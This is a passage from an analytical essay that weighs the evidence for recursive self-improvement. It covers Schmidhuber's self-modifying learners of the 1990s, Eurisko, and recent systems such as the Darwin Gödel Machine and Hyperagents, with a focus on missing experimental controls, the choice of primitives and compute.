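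The rise in the function task may be a side effect of more frequent rewards. After each EndSelfMod, the instruction for changing probabilities, IncProb, has no effect until five more rewards have arrived, so the wait shortens as rewards become more common. If the graph counts only the calls that took effect, the frequency would rise with reward even if the probability of drawing IncProb stayed the same. The graph does appear to count only those calls, because the learner made about 500,000 self-modifications in 940 million instruction cycles, or one in 1,900, although at the start it drew IncProb one time in seven.

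The later fall can also be explained without learned restraint. The finished program for the eighth power doesn't contain IncProb, and the probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so every increase in the probabilities of that program's instructions left less probability for IncProb.

Schmidhuber and colleagues report that this learner ended with 21 strongly modified cells. The solution occupies the same number, with 20 cells for its five calculating steps and one for the closing jump. Second-order changes may have helped along the way, but by the end the learner had strongly fixed a way of computing the function, and there is no sign of a learned way of modifying itself.

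Of the 500,000 self-modifications, only about 200 (one in 2,500) were still in force at the end. The figure of 200 is hard to reconcile with the printed rule, under which one call of IncProb multiplies the odds of a value by 1.15. At that rate, reaching the final probabilities would have taken about 50 calls in most of the solution's cells and about 950 in total. Either one stack entry covers several calls or the real steps were larger. Either way, SSA clearly rejected the great majority of changes, but we would need the survival rate at different times to see whether the learner's proposals improved.

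### What each change was worth

The 1994 report gives enough figures for a rough estimate of whether earlier self-changes improved later ones in the variable-writing task. The numbers of changes below are interpolated from the reported rates.

| Period | Changes made | Net growth in surviving changes | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 million steps | about 100,000 | 66 | 9.1 |
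| Steps 400 to 500 million | about 660,000 | 12 | 1.4 |

For each change made, the number of surviving changes and the gain in reward both fell by a factor of about 40. This looks like the opposite of compounding, but it isn't strong evidence against rung 3 because easy improvements run out. To control for that, an experiment would have had to give an early and a late method the same remaining problem.

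### Plateaus and bursts

Progress came in bursts. In the variable-writing task, the learner first got 21 variables right at step 109 million and did not beat that record for another 98 million steps. It then reached 23, 24, 25 and 26 within 18 million steps. The two maze runs had similar bursts. Schmidhuber wrote that such speed-ups indicate useful shifts of inductive bias. That claim is unlikely to be wrong, since any change to the policy that improves performance is such a shift.

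A search with a fixed method also produces a long wait followed by a burst of improvements when one discovery makes others possible. Suppose a program has a 1 per cent chance of making a key discovery in any million steps, and that the discovery makes possible four refinements, found one after another at an average of 5 million steps each. The program will typically take about 100 million steps to make the discovery, then break its record four times in about 20 million steps, without any change in how it searches.

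The growth of the stack is a slightly better clue than the records themselves. If a burst came from a better way of making changes, we would expect useful changes to accumulate faster during it.

| Maze run | Surviving changes before the burst | Added during the burst | Rate before, per million steps | Rate during, per million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable inputs | 25 in 8.0 million steps | 7 in 2.5 million | 3.1 | 2.8 |
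| Unreliable inputs | 138 in 916 million steps | 51 in 99 million | 0.15 | 0.5 |

In the run with reliable inputs, self-changes accumulated no faster than their earlier average. In the other run, they accumulated more than three times as fast. This speedup is probably the strongest hint of recursive self-improvement in the 1994 report, but the rate would also rise if an earlier change had made more of the possible changes useful. Schmidhuber doesn't report how many changes the learner tried in each period, so we can't tell whether a larger share of them succeeded.

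### Experiments that could have separated the explanations

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists three kinds of evidence needed to support a claim of recursive self-improvement: an observed change to the updating mechanism, later use of the changed mechanism, and a controlled comparison of its updates with those of the old one. The 1990s run records arguably supply the first two.

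The most natural experiment for the 1994 learner would have been the replacement test proposed in *From Grind to Grasp*, which swaps one inherited component for its predecessor and leaves everything else unchanged. The learner's stack already held the old tables, so Schmidhuber could have copied the whole system at step 800 million, restored the old probability of IncP in cell 14 in one copy, and continued both versions many times with different random draws. If the unaltered version had found useful changes sooner across these runs, that would have been direct evidence for rung 3. A billion steps took about half a day on a workstation of the time.

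Testing the learned method on a new task would be harder to pass, and in this system the result would also be harder to interpret. One table holds both the solution and the method of self-modification, so a learner transferred late in its run would first have to unlearn its old solution. It might do worse than a new learner even if it had become better at modifying itself.

A third measure is the gain per self-change over time, compared with that of a fixed modifier to account for the task's growing difficulty. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that such comparisons should count the resources used to discover the better method. The 1990s learners already met this condition because their measured run time included the time they spent learning.

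Researchers still sometimes treat a recursive design as evidence of recursive self-improvement. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, built a language-model agent that edits its own weights between stretches of work and withdraws any edit that fails a check, much as SSA does. They call it recursive "by construction" because each round starts with the agent that the last one left. In four rounds it kept one edit, which raised the share of household tasks it completed from 41.6 to 45.2 per cent. The agent did improve, but because no second edit succeeded, there is no evidence that the first made later ones better.

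### The fixed-modifier control in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software, have made these tests much more practical. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple agent and ran 80 rounds of self-modification. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and shows it a record of its own performance, and the agent rewrites part of its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying language model stays the same.

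In the control, the original agent edited all the others. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without the archive, which always continued from the latest working agent. The figures are percentages of programming tasks solved on two sets of tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Agents edit themselves | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent edits all others | 39.0 | 28.0 |
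| Agents edit themselves, no archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

With the modifier fixed, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 when the modifier could change. A fixed method of change therefore accounts for more than half of the rise on each benchmark. A comparison like Schmidhuber's in 1994, with a system that couldn't change at all, would not have shown this.

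The remaining gap favours self-modification, though they report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent. Their explanation depends on their stated assumption that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at rewriting itself. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, 7 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver relied on comparing an evolving improver with a frozen one, which does not establish exactly what improved.

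### Looking inside those runs

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether its edits responded to the failures that prompted them. The system usually picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random to prompt the next edit. If the edits responded to these failures, they should have repaired the chosen task more often than the agent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits, they repaired the chosen task 8.3 per cent of the time and the others 11.6 per cent of the time. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points or more, but it can't rule out a small one. An edit can also be useful without being aimed at the failure that prompted it.

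Better agents didn't produce larger score gains when they edited either. The change in score from one agent to the next fell by an average of 2.1 points every ten generations. A typical edit repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. He then simulated the runs on SWE-bench with edits whose average effect was zero, so any improvement had to come from the archive and the selection rules. The median best scores in the simulations were 51 per cent for the self-editing version, 44 for the fixed editor and 24 without the archive, compared with 50, 39 and 23 in the real runs. Selection from undirected changes is therefore enough to produce curves like these, although other mechanisms might have produced them too.

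The self-editing version and the fixed editor did differ in how often their edits left a working agent. On SWE-bench, the self-editing version's rate rose from 43 per cent of attempts in the first half of the run to 55 per cent in the second. The fixed editor's rate fell from 42 to 23 per cent, apparently because the agents it had to edit became less and less like itself. This second-order effect is useful, but producing more usable candidates falls short of getting better at seeing what to change.

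The same analysis would suit the 1990s learners. Schmidhuber's phrase "directed mutations" implies that changes were made where they were needed. With a log of every attempted change, he could have tested this by comparing their success with that of randomly placed changes.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) challenges the assumption that a high-scoring agent is worth modifying. It calls the problem the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch". A strong agent may have weak descendants while a weaker one founds a better line, as The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* explains. The system therefore rates each agent by the combined results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it chooses where to continue by Thompson sampling. It randomly draws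 a plausible success rate for each clade, given the results so far, and expands the clade with the highest draw, so little-tried lines can still be chosen.

SSA also credits a change with the results of later changes, but it follows a single line of descent, so there is no second line to compare it with. Scoring whole clades allows that comparison but doesn't fully isolate skill at self-modification. A clade can do well because its founder was good at the tasks, since descendants inherit working code as well as a way of editing it. In He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine, most of a measured difference between parents passed to their offspring.

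### Moving the modifier to a new task

The cleanest results come from experiments that separate the modifier from what it modifies. Chen and colleagues describe one such experiment, a swap test of a system called MetaRSI. Two copies of the same program started at the same level. The original improver modified one and an updated improver modified the other, on the same budget. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9, which supports rung 3 for MetaRSI.

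In the *Hyperagents* experiments, Zhang and colleagues went further and changed the task as well. They let a program that can rewrite both its task-solving part and its editing part develop on two jobs, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for a simulated robot. Then they moved it to a third, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the editing part so that it could improve only the task-solving part. After 50 rounds, these were the median gains in test score over five runs:

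| What they transferred | Gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing (both parts as at the start) | 0.0 |
| The task-solving part | 0.100 |
| The editing part | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the editing part, so what the program had learned about making changes was useful on a job it had never seen. This is far stronger evidence for rung 3 than anything in the 1990s records. The gain was large partly because the initial program scored zero on grading, as its answers were in the wrong format. Learning to notice and fix that kind of fault may account for much of the difference.

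Rung 4 was harder to demonstrate. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 200 rounds on the grading task and let the editing part keep changing. The transferred version reached 0.640 and a version that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred version had a large advantage over 50 rounds with a frozen editor, but the version that started from scratch nearly caught up with more rounds and an editor it could change.

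## How much the designers supplied: instructions, task order, scoring and compute

The learners of the 1990s started with between 7 and 21 simple instructions, all equally likely, whereas the hyperagents started with a language model that could already write programs. But researchers had chosen those instructions, decided what to reward and, in some experiments, arranged the tasks from easy to hard. A sceptic could object that the tasks were toys, that the computers were too slow for anything larger, and that well-chosen instructions accounted for much of the learners' success. In his 1994 report, Schmidhuber himself called the tasks "toy problems" and warned that results depended heavily on the instructions.

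### What people fixed in advance

The researchers describe no human intervention once a run had begun. These are the main things they decided beforehand in three of the experiments:

| | Writing 30 variables (1994) | Five functions (1997) | Seven goals in a maze (1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 17 general, 2 for the task | 7 | 8 combined moves and turns, 1 jump |
| Size of a probability change | Set by the learner | 15 per cent | Set by a learning rate the researchers tuned |
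| Reward | Number of correct variables | 1 for an answer within 0.0001 | 1 divided by the length of the route |
| Order of tasks | One task throughout | Easy to hard, as the learner progressed | Near to far, in four sets of ten epochs |

The designers also fixed the success-story algorithm (SSA) and the definition of time, which affects every average that SSA compares. In 1994, only operations on the tables of probabilities counted as taking time, so arithmetic took none. Schmidhuber chose this measure because direct readings of processor time had proved unreliable.

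The instructions for the function task also limited self-modification, a limit that Schmidhuber and colleagues do not discuss. In the 1994 system, IncP finds its arguments through the work cells, so the learner can calculate which probability to change. In the function task, IncProb takes its arguments directly from the program cells, and no instruction compares numbers or jumps on a condition, so neither the inputs nor the results of any calculation could influence the next change. The learner could still make some changes more often than others, and SSA could filter them by reward.

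The order of the functions helped the learner considerably by breaking the final problem into small parts. At first, every trial used the easiest function. Each time reward rose by more than a set threshold over the two most recent trials, the program made the next function 1 percentage point more likely. After 100 such increases, the next function had replaced the old one and the process began again, without anyone having to judge the learner's progress.

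The scoring also helped, possibly by accident, because it applied the same tolerance to every function, although high powers of small numbers are tiny. For the eighth power, an answer of 0 counted as correct whenever x + y − z lay between about −0.32 and 0.32. The article doesn't give the range of the inputs, so we can't tell how often this happened. The tolerance may have given the learner some easy rewards along the way, but it doesn't undermine the final result, since the learner's most probable program did compute the eighth power.

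The designers supplied less help in the other tasks. The writing task had no easier version to start with, though the learner received partial credit. It took 286,918 rewards to get all 30 variables right for the first time, and if only a perfect set had earned a reward, it would have had nothing to learn from until then. The two agents in the keys-and-doors world had neither easier tasks nor partial credit, but they had instructions for turning relative to their own key, their own door or the goal. If those instructions work at any distance, they give the agents the direction of each object, which helps a lot because the agents can see only 50 pixels ahead.

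Arranging tasks in advance is not human steering in the strict sense of rung 5, which means picking out good changes during a run. The function task is still the weakest evidence of independence because its sequence revealed so much of the solution.

### What a good instruction is worth

In the 1997 experiment that used Levin search on a large maze, the designers supplied nine instructions, which Schmidhuber and colleagues describe as the "initial bias provided by the programmer". Eight of them combine several actions, such as going forward until the field on the left is free and then turning left. The ninth jumps to another instruction a chosen number of times.

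The program that solved the maze consists of two moves and two jumps. Levin search had to pick each of these from nine instructions, and each jump also needed one of four addresses and one of six repetition counts. The program's probability was therefore

(1/9)⁴ · (1/4)² · (1/6)² ≈ 2.65 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 2.65 in ten million.

If the researchers had supplied 18 instructions, and the extra nine were useless in this maze, the first factor would have been (1/18)⁴, 16 times smaller. Search time is roughly inversely proportional to the probability, so the search would have taken about 16 times as long. Only the first row of the table below comes from the article, and the others are estimates based on it.

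| Instructions available | Probability of the program | Search steps |
|---|---|---|
| As in the article | 1 in 3.8 million | 97 million |
| Jumps with up to 15 repetitions instead of 6 | 1 in 24 million | 610 million |
| 18 instructions instead of 9 | 1 in 60 million | 1.6 billion |
| Nine simpler instructions | 1 in 266 million | 6.8 billion |

The limit of 15 repetitions comes from the researchers' smaller maze. The last row assumes separate instructions for stepping forward, testing the field on the left and turning. The shortest equivalent program then has five instructions, three of which need an address. With either of the last two instruction sets, Levin search would have needed more than a billion steps, the point at which the researchers recorded Q-learning as having failed.

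For this method, a maze's difficulty depends on the length of the shortest program that solves it, so the number of fields is a poor guide. The maze had 952 free fields, compared with only 23 in one that Andrew McCallum had used in 1995, and the researchers could reasonably call it large for its time. But it was regular enough for a program of four instructions to solve. If a maze of the same size needed 20 different moves with no repeating pattern, the program's probability would be about 1 in 10¹⁹. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledged this limit and recommended the method for tasks that look complex but have simple solutions.

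In 1994 Schmidhuber similarly wrote that a task that takes the self-modifying learner a few minutes with one set of instructions may take a day with another. If "a few minutes" means five, a day is nearly 300 times as long. The remark suggests that he had tried more than one set, but he reported results for only one and explicitly left the effects of different sets unstudied. We therefore don't know how well the learner would have done with instructions less suited to the task.

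The instructions can't fully explain the learner's results. In the writing task, the version with policy changes switched off had the same instructions for acting on the variables but earned almost nothing beyond the free point. The primitives objection is therefore weak against the claim that the learner improved its performance (rung 2), but much stronger against the claim that the method would work as well on other problems.

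### Why some help is unavoidable

Both the 1994 report and the 1997 article open with an argument that no learner can succeed without favourable assumptions. Learning from examples works only if the examples have something in common with the cases that follow, and most possible sets of data have no such regularity. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than itself, and the rest have almost no pattern.

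Schmidhuber and colleagues concluded that learning can carry over only between tasks "of a particularly friendly kind". Choosing instructions that suit a task is therefore a normal part of building a learner. In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber recommended adding more prior knowledge for large problems, and a single instruction could be a complete program, such as a neural-network learning algorithm. He thought his method would be most useful when designers had built what they knew into the instructions and expected further regularities they did not yet know.

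This is a good reply to anyone who demands a learner with no built-in assumptions, but it doesn't settle how much of a particular result is due to the learner. In the function task, for instance, the designers included multiplication. Without it, the remaining instructions could only copy, add and subtract, so no program could have computed any of the three powers. The learner still had to find the right operations, order and arguments, though the designers' sequence of tasks made this much easier.

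### Would more compute have helped?

A billion steps of the 1994 system took about half a day on a Sun SPARC 10 workstation, or roughly 23,000 steps a second. In 2020, Schmidhuber wrote that compute had been 100,000 times more expensive at the time of these experiments. Slow machines surely held the research back on large tasks, but even a 100,000-fold increase in compute helps program search only a little.

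Each program cell in the function task has seven possible values, so each additional cell a blind search must get right multiplies the work by seven. A compute budget 100,000 times larger therefore covers slightly less than six more cells, or about one and a half instructions, since an instruction and its arguments take up four cells.

The same limit applies to the eighth power. The learner averaged about nine instruction cycles per trial. If we count each cycle as one of the 1994 time steps, the 10¹⁷ trials estimated for random search would have taken the workstation about 1.3 million years. A machine 100,000 times faster would still need about 13 years. The learner, which could build on the easier functions, needed about a billionth as many trials, so a good sequence of tasks sped up learning far more than several decades of cheaper hardware would have.

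More compute would have helped, though less dramatically. The average reward in the 1994 runs was still rising when they ended, so longer runs would probably have raised scores. Longer runs on harder tasks would also have been a good test of recursion. A search with a fixed method needs the full amount of added computation for every extra cell, whereas a learner that gets better at changing itself should need less and less. Extra compute can't produce that improvement, but it would give it more time to appear.

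Limited compute is a poor explanation for the missing controls. One workstation could have completed ten runs of the writing task with a self-modifying learner and ten with a fixed modifier in about ten days. By 2020, Schmidhuber's original run could have been repeated about 100,000 times for what it first cost.

### What a small task can establish

The size of the tasks matters for some claims but hardly for others. One small example is enough to show that a program can improve its own policy under a fixed undo rule. Rung 3 doesn't need a large task either, since a swap test would have worked well in a grid maze.

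But compounding, on rung 4, needs room for one improvement to lead to another many times over. The writing task has a maximum score of 30, the maze has a best route of 14 moves, and the series of functions stops at the eighth power. A learner that was getting steadily better at improving itself would soon have reached these limits, so the tasks could have shown at most the first few rounds of compounding.

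In 1997 Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote that they had "barely scratched" SSA's potential for realistic problems. They also saw little benefit in using their methods on simple mazes where the learner can tell exactly where it is. Schmidhuber later called the experiments "challenging", which fits the keys-and-doors world better than the 1994 tasks.

### Eurisko and human pruning

Douglas Lenat had already run into the problem of choosing primitives. His 1976 program AM proposed new mathematical concepts by altering small pieces of Lisp code. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed AM's success to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics, which meant that a small change to the code for a useful concept often produced another useful concept. He wanted AM's successor, Eurisko, to discover new heuristics (rules of thumb) as well, but making the same alterations to heuristics almost always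 produced useless results. He made progress only after designing a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of parts, so that small alterations usually made sense.

In *Discovery Systems*, Ken Haase (1987) wrote that AM had not fulfilled its apparent promise. He credited Lenat's work on Eurisko with revealing that a discovery program needs a close fit between the form of its representations and their meaning. This generalizes the primitives objection. A program that improves itself through small changes depends on someone having chosen a language in which small changes are worth trying.

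Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet. Eurisko then altered the fleet, simulated battles, and turned the results into design rules that guided later alterations. It used 1,300 hours of computing and, according to the journalist George Johnson, simulated about 10,000 battles. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. An important ship in the second tournament was designed using a rule Eurisko had derived for the first, which was to choose nearly extreme values.

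In one respect Eurisko's record is better evidence of recursive improvement than the records of the 1990s, because we can read the rule and see how it guided a later design. The tournament was also a much harder test than a grid maze. But about every 12 hours Lenat reviewed Eurisko's output, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. We can't tell whether the program would have kept its useful rules without him. He had also hoped Eurisko would rewrite its own control code, but its attempts always led to bugs.

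Schmidhuber criticised this reliance on a person in his 1987 thesis. According to Ren and colleagues, he objected that Eurisko could not assign credit on its own, so its user had to interpret the results and prune unproductive heuristics. The criticism is fair, but it largely doesn't apply to the 1994 system, because SSA did the pruning. The 1990s experiments clearly needed less human steering than Eurisko, even though their tasks were much simpler.

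### Language models as building blocks

In their 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, suggest that the early methods did not scale because they had to search vast spaces of assembly-like code or raw network weights. They argue that language models drastically reduce that search, because a system can now express and carry out changes to itself in natural language.

A program that edits code one character at a time, choosing from 100 characters, has 10⁶⁰⁰ possible edits of 300 characters, and almost none of them would run. A language model proposes workable edits far more often. In Rong He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, about half of the self-editing version's attempts resulted in a working agent.

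But better primitives also help a fixed method of self-modification, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's control runs showed. So although the survey explains why modern agents improve on much larger tasks, it doesn't show that the 1990s learners would have improved recursively with better primitives.

The 1994 learner's designers gave it arithmetic, jumps and a few ways to change probabilities. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers gave it a language model that it cannot alter, trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code. Anyone who rejects the 1990s results because people supplied the building blocks would have to reject the modern results for the same reason.

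## Evidence from later use: re-implementations, revivals and low adoption

By 2003 Schmidhuber had turned to different designs, and hardly anyone outside his group took up the old ones, although a learner that kept getting better at improving itself would have been worth building on. A team in Southampton rebuilt the 1994 system in 2019, and Schmidhuber's group returned to self-modifying networks in 2022. These later researchers had much faster computers, and some of them ran the kind of control that the 1990s experiments lacked.

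### The successors of 2002 and 2003

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) of 2002 solves a series of problems using an extended form of Levin search. It spends part of its time on programs that call or edit earlier solutions, and the rest on programs written from scratch. If a solution has probability p under the initial settings and takes t steps to run, OOPS finds it within about 8t/p steps. Adaptive Levin search had no such limit on search time, so success at one goal in the 1997 maze could make the next goal much harder to find. OOPS fixed this, but its top-level search is still a fixed procedure.

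With the Gödel machine of 2003, Schmidhuber tried to make every part of the program modifiable. In the paper that introduced it, he wrote that its predecessor OOPS does not suit reinforcement learning directly, because a proper test of one behaviour may take the learner's whole life. The success-story algorithm (SSA) works within a single life, but it judges changes by past reward and "does not necessarily encourage provably optimal ones". He saw similar drawbacks in his 1987 proposal, in Lenat's Eurisko, and in networks that learn to learn by gradient descent. He thought any of these earlier methods could still supply the Gödel machine's starting policy.

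He objected to how the earlier systems chose their changes. He didn't argue that the self-modifying learners had failed to improve, and he cited their success in solving a complex task, which is evidence for rung 2 of the ladder. Requiring proof also limits a Gödel machine, which must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful with the time and memory it has, whereas SSA can keep a change that works for reasons nobody understands. The turn to proof is therefore weak evidence about whether the 1994 learner got better at changing itself.

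### The Southampton rebuild

In *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019), researchers at the University of Southampton re-implemented incremental self-improvement with SSA. They suspected that the original system had trouble interpreting its inputs because it had to build every perceptual routine out of operations such as additions and jumps. So they gave some versions a neural network and instructions for using and changing it, and let the learner decide when to do either.

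The learners lived in mazes on a 13-by-13 grid and could sense only whether the four neighbouring fields were free. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and put the learner back at a start, with no signal that a new attempt had begun. Ten easy mazes had routes of 4 to 8 steps, and ten difficult ones had routes of 11 to 30. A life lasted 5 million steps in the easy mazes and 80 million in the difficult ones. For comparison, the researchers ran DRQN, a deep reinforcement learning method from 2015 that combines Q-learning with a recurrent network. These are average rewards over a whole life, where 1 is the best possible:

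| Learner | Easy, fixed start | Difficult, fixed start | Difficult, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Incremental self-improvement | 0.313 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| The same with a small network | 0.325 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| DRQN | 0.615 | 0.304 | 0.295 |
| Incremental self-improvement using DRQN | 0.592 | 0.310 | 0.361 |

The plain system earned nearly seven times as much reward as random movement in the easy mazes and just over twice as much in the difficult ones. This independently supports the basic 1994 finding that the learner earns more reward because of its own changes.

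In the difficult mazes, however, DRQN earned 13 to 14 times as much reward as the plain system. The plain system found some good changes early but then stopped improving, having learned little more than to prefer one direction. A low ceiling could explain such a plateau in the 1990s tasks, but not here, because the plain system was earning only about 2 per cent of the possible reward.

The version with a small network kept improving throughout its life, which suggests that the plain system's instructions limited its improvement. The version that could call on DRQN learned to use the network's output near the goal, where it was good, and to ignore it in misleading corridors. With random starts in the difficult mazes, this version got stuck significantly less often than DRQN alone, but its higher average reward was not statistically significant.

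None of these comparisons isolates self-modification, because every version of the 1994 system could change its own policy and none had a fixed method of change. The nearest thing to a test was varying how many copies of the two policy-changing instructions the learner started with. With eleven copies of each, 22 of the plain system's 39 instructions changed the policy, compared with 2 of 19 with one copy of each. In the difficult mazes with a fixed start, the plain system scored 0.023 either way, while the version with a small network scored 0.069 with the extra copies and 0.041 without them. The starting rate of self-modification therefore mattered for one version, but we can't tell what either version gained from being able to alter that rate.

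The Southampton researchers nevertheless concluded that their learners were learning to learn, because changes made well after the initial burst of progress kept surviving SSA. This is weak evidence because they counted surviving changes rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, and because SSA had tested the later changes fewer times. They acknowledged the second problem for the sharp peak at the end of each life. Unlike Schmidhuber, they also did not count the time spent on self-modification, so their learners were under less pressure to use it efficiently.

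Their results also bear on the bursts of progress in the 1990s runs. They suggested that learning had come in steps because useful perceptual routines were hard to assemble, and that progress became smooth when a network did this work. This fits the simpler explanation of the bursts, which doesn't assume that the learner had found a better way of making changes.

### The self-referential network in 2022

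The 1993 network had to spell out the binary address of each weight it wanted to change. The successor that Irie and colleagues built changes many weights at once by association. At each step, the table of weights W turns the input into an output and three other things: a key k, a query q and a step size β between 0 and 1. The network then updates itself by the rule

W ← W + β · (Wφ(q) − Wφ(k)) ⊗ φ(k).

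Here φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other, giving a change for each weight in the table. This makes the network's response to the key more like its response to the query.

For example, one row of W might have the weights 0.8 and 0.2, with φ(k) = (0.9, 0.1), φ(q) = (0.1, 0.9) and β = 0.5. The row's response to the key is 0.74 and its response to the query is 0.26. The rule multiplies the difference, −0.48, by β to get −0.24, then adds 90% of that to the first weight and 10% to the second. The weights become 0.584 and 0.176, and the response to the key falls to about 0.54. The rows that produce k, q and β change in the same way, so each update can alter how the network makes the next one.

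One limit of the 1993 design remains. Gradient descent trains the starting weights, and the network loses its own changes at the end of each sequence or game.

The first tests were few-shot tasks, in which the network sees one or five labelled images from each of five classes and then classifies a new image. The most useful comparison is with DeltaNet, in which one network writes the weights of another but is itself fixed after training, making it close to a fixed-modifier control. With one example per class, the self-referential network classified 97.4 per cent of handwritten characters correctly and DeltaNet 97.2 per cent. On photographs from the Mini-ImageNet collection, both scored 47.0 per cent with one example per class, and DeltaNet was slightly ahead with five, at 62.7 per cent to 61.4. Being able to change the modifier made no clear difference on these tasks.

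Irie and colleagues expected self-modification to matter more when a network has to adapt to different kinds of task. In one experiment, a stream of characters suddenly switched to photographs. In another, they trained a single network on six video games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, and tested it on levels it had not seen. The ProcGen experiment included a version of their network without self-modification.

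| Network | What can change during a run | Photographs after the switch (per cent correct) | ProcGen score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modification | No weights | – | 15.3 |
| DeltaNet | Weights, by a fixed modifier | 50.4 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential network | All the layer's weights, including the modifier | 53.3 | 20.0 |

On ProcGen, the fixed modifier accounts for 3.3 of the 4.7 points that separate the self-referential network from the version without self-modification. The remaining 1.4 points are smaller than the standard deviation between results, about 1.8. The gain of 2.9 points after the switch to photographs is better evidence that a changeable modifier can help, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

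In another test, the researchers wiped the network's changes at regular intervals, and its ProcGen score fell to 16.1, close to that of the version without self-modification. This confirms that the changes were useful and had to last, but not that the network was getting better at making them. Irie and colleagues planned to design tasks "for specifically measuring the ability to self-improve" in later work. The 2022 results support the idea that a network can usefully rewrite all of its weights, but they can't support an experimental claim from 1993, because the papers of that year reported no experiments.

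### Learning without forgetting

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, trained the same kind of network to learn one task after another. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they acquire new ones, and this one did too when gradient descent optimised it only for learning each task as it arrived. After it learned a second five-class task, its accuracy on the first fell to about 20 per cent, which is chance level. When the training objective also included performance on earlier tasks, the network kept what it had learned.

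After further training on longer sequences, the network scored 84.5 per cent on a standard test that splits handwritten digits into five successive tasks, against 73.6 for the best other method in the comparison. In a harder version that requires telling all ten digits apart, it scored 84.3 against 79.0. It did much worse on more varied images. Even with a pre-trained vision model, it scored 68.3 and 61.5 per cent on simplified versions of two benchmarks, while leading methods had scored between 81 and 89 on the full versions.

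So a self-modifying network can carry out a good learning algorithm, as Schmidhuber argued in 1993. But gradient descent found that algorithm using an objective the researchers wrote, and when that objective did not account for forgetting, it found an algorithm that forgets. Irie and colleagues mentioned the possibility of also measuring whether earlier learning speeds up later learning, which would come closer to rung 3, but they focused on the usual measures of accuracy and forgetting.

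### Removing the outer optimiser

Kirsch and Schmidhuber did not use gradient descent in their 2022 experiments. A network of the same general kind started with random weights and modified itself for 1,000 steps. The system stored the result, then picked a stored version to run next, strongly favouring those that had earned more reward. The networks themselves made all changes to the weights.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber's baseline is a fixed-modifier control of the kind missing from the 1994 report. It selects among versions in the same way but replaces the network's own changes with random noise, whose size they tuned. The first task was to choose between two options, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that gave nothing. Self-modification found the right option after about 40 rounds, and noise did equally well. The second task was Cartpole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving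 cart. The self-modifying networks improved faster than the baseline and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber took this to suggest that the system had selected good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies.

Of the revivals, this one best supports the idea behind the 1994 system. But its update rule, unlike noise, changes many weights in a coordinated pattern that depends on the input, so it might beat noise even if the networks never got better at using it. Ruling this out would have required a swap test between early and late networks. The researchers ran five trials and described their evaluation as "minimalistic".

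### How widely others used the methods

As late as the 2006 revision of his Gödel machine paper, Schmidhuber wrote that there had been "little work in this vein outside our own labs". The bibliography of the Southampton study suggests that this hardly changed over the next decade. The applications of self-modifying policies it cites, to multi-agent, noisy and partially observable tasks, all date from 1997 to 2002 and all have Schmidhuber or his co-author Jieyu Zhao as an author. Kirsch and Schmidhuber observed in 2022 that almost no neural networks that learn from examples in their input were fully self-referential.

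Peng (2020), in *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning*, traces meta-learning to Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis and writes that it "motivates many recent advances". But Peng sorts modern methods into black-box, metric-based, layered and Bayesian kinds, with no category for programs that rewrite themselves under an undo rule. Peng also writes that the thesis achieved learning to learn with self-improvement, although Schmidhuber had conceded that his results did not show self-reference. Researchers can cite an idea without running the program, so citation counts would exaggerate how much people used these methods.

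Later use of the 1997 article has been similar. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025), a doctoral thesis supervised by Schmidhuber, draws on the article to define learning as making an agent's reward rise over time, and meta-learning as making it rise faster. But five of the thesis's research chapters describe learners trained by a fixed outer procedure, and only one tries to remove that procedure.

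### Why so few people used them

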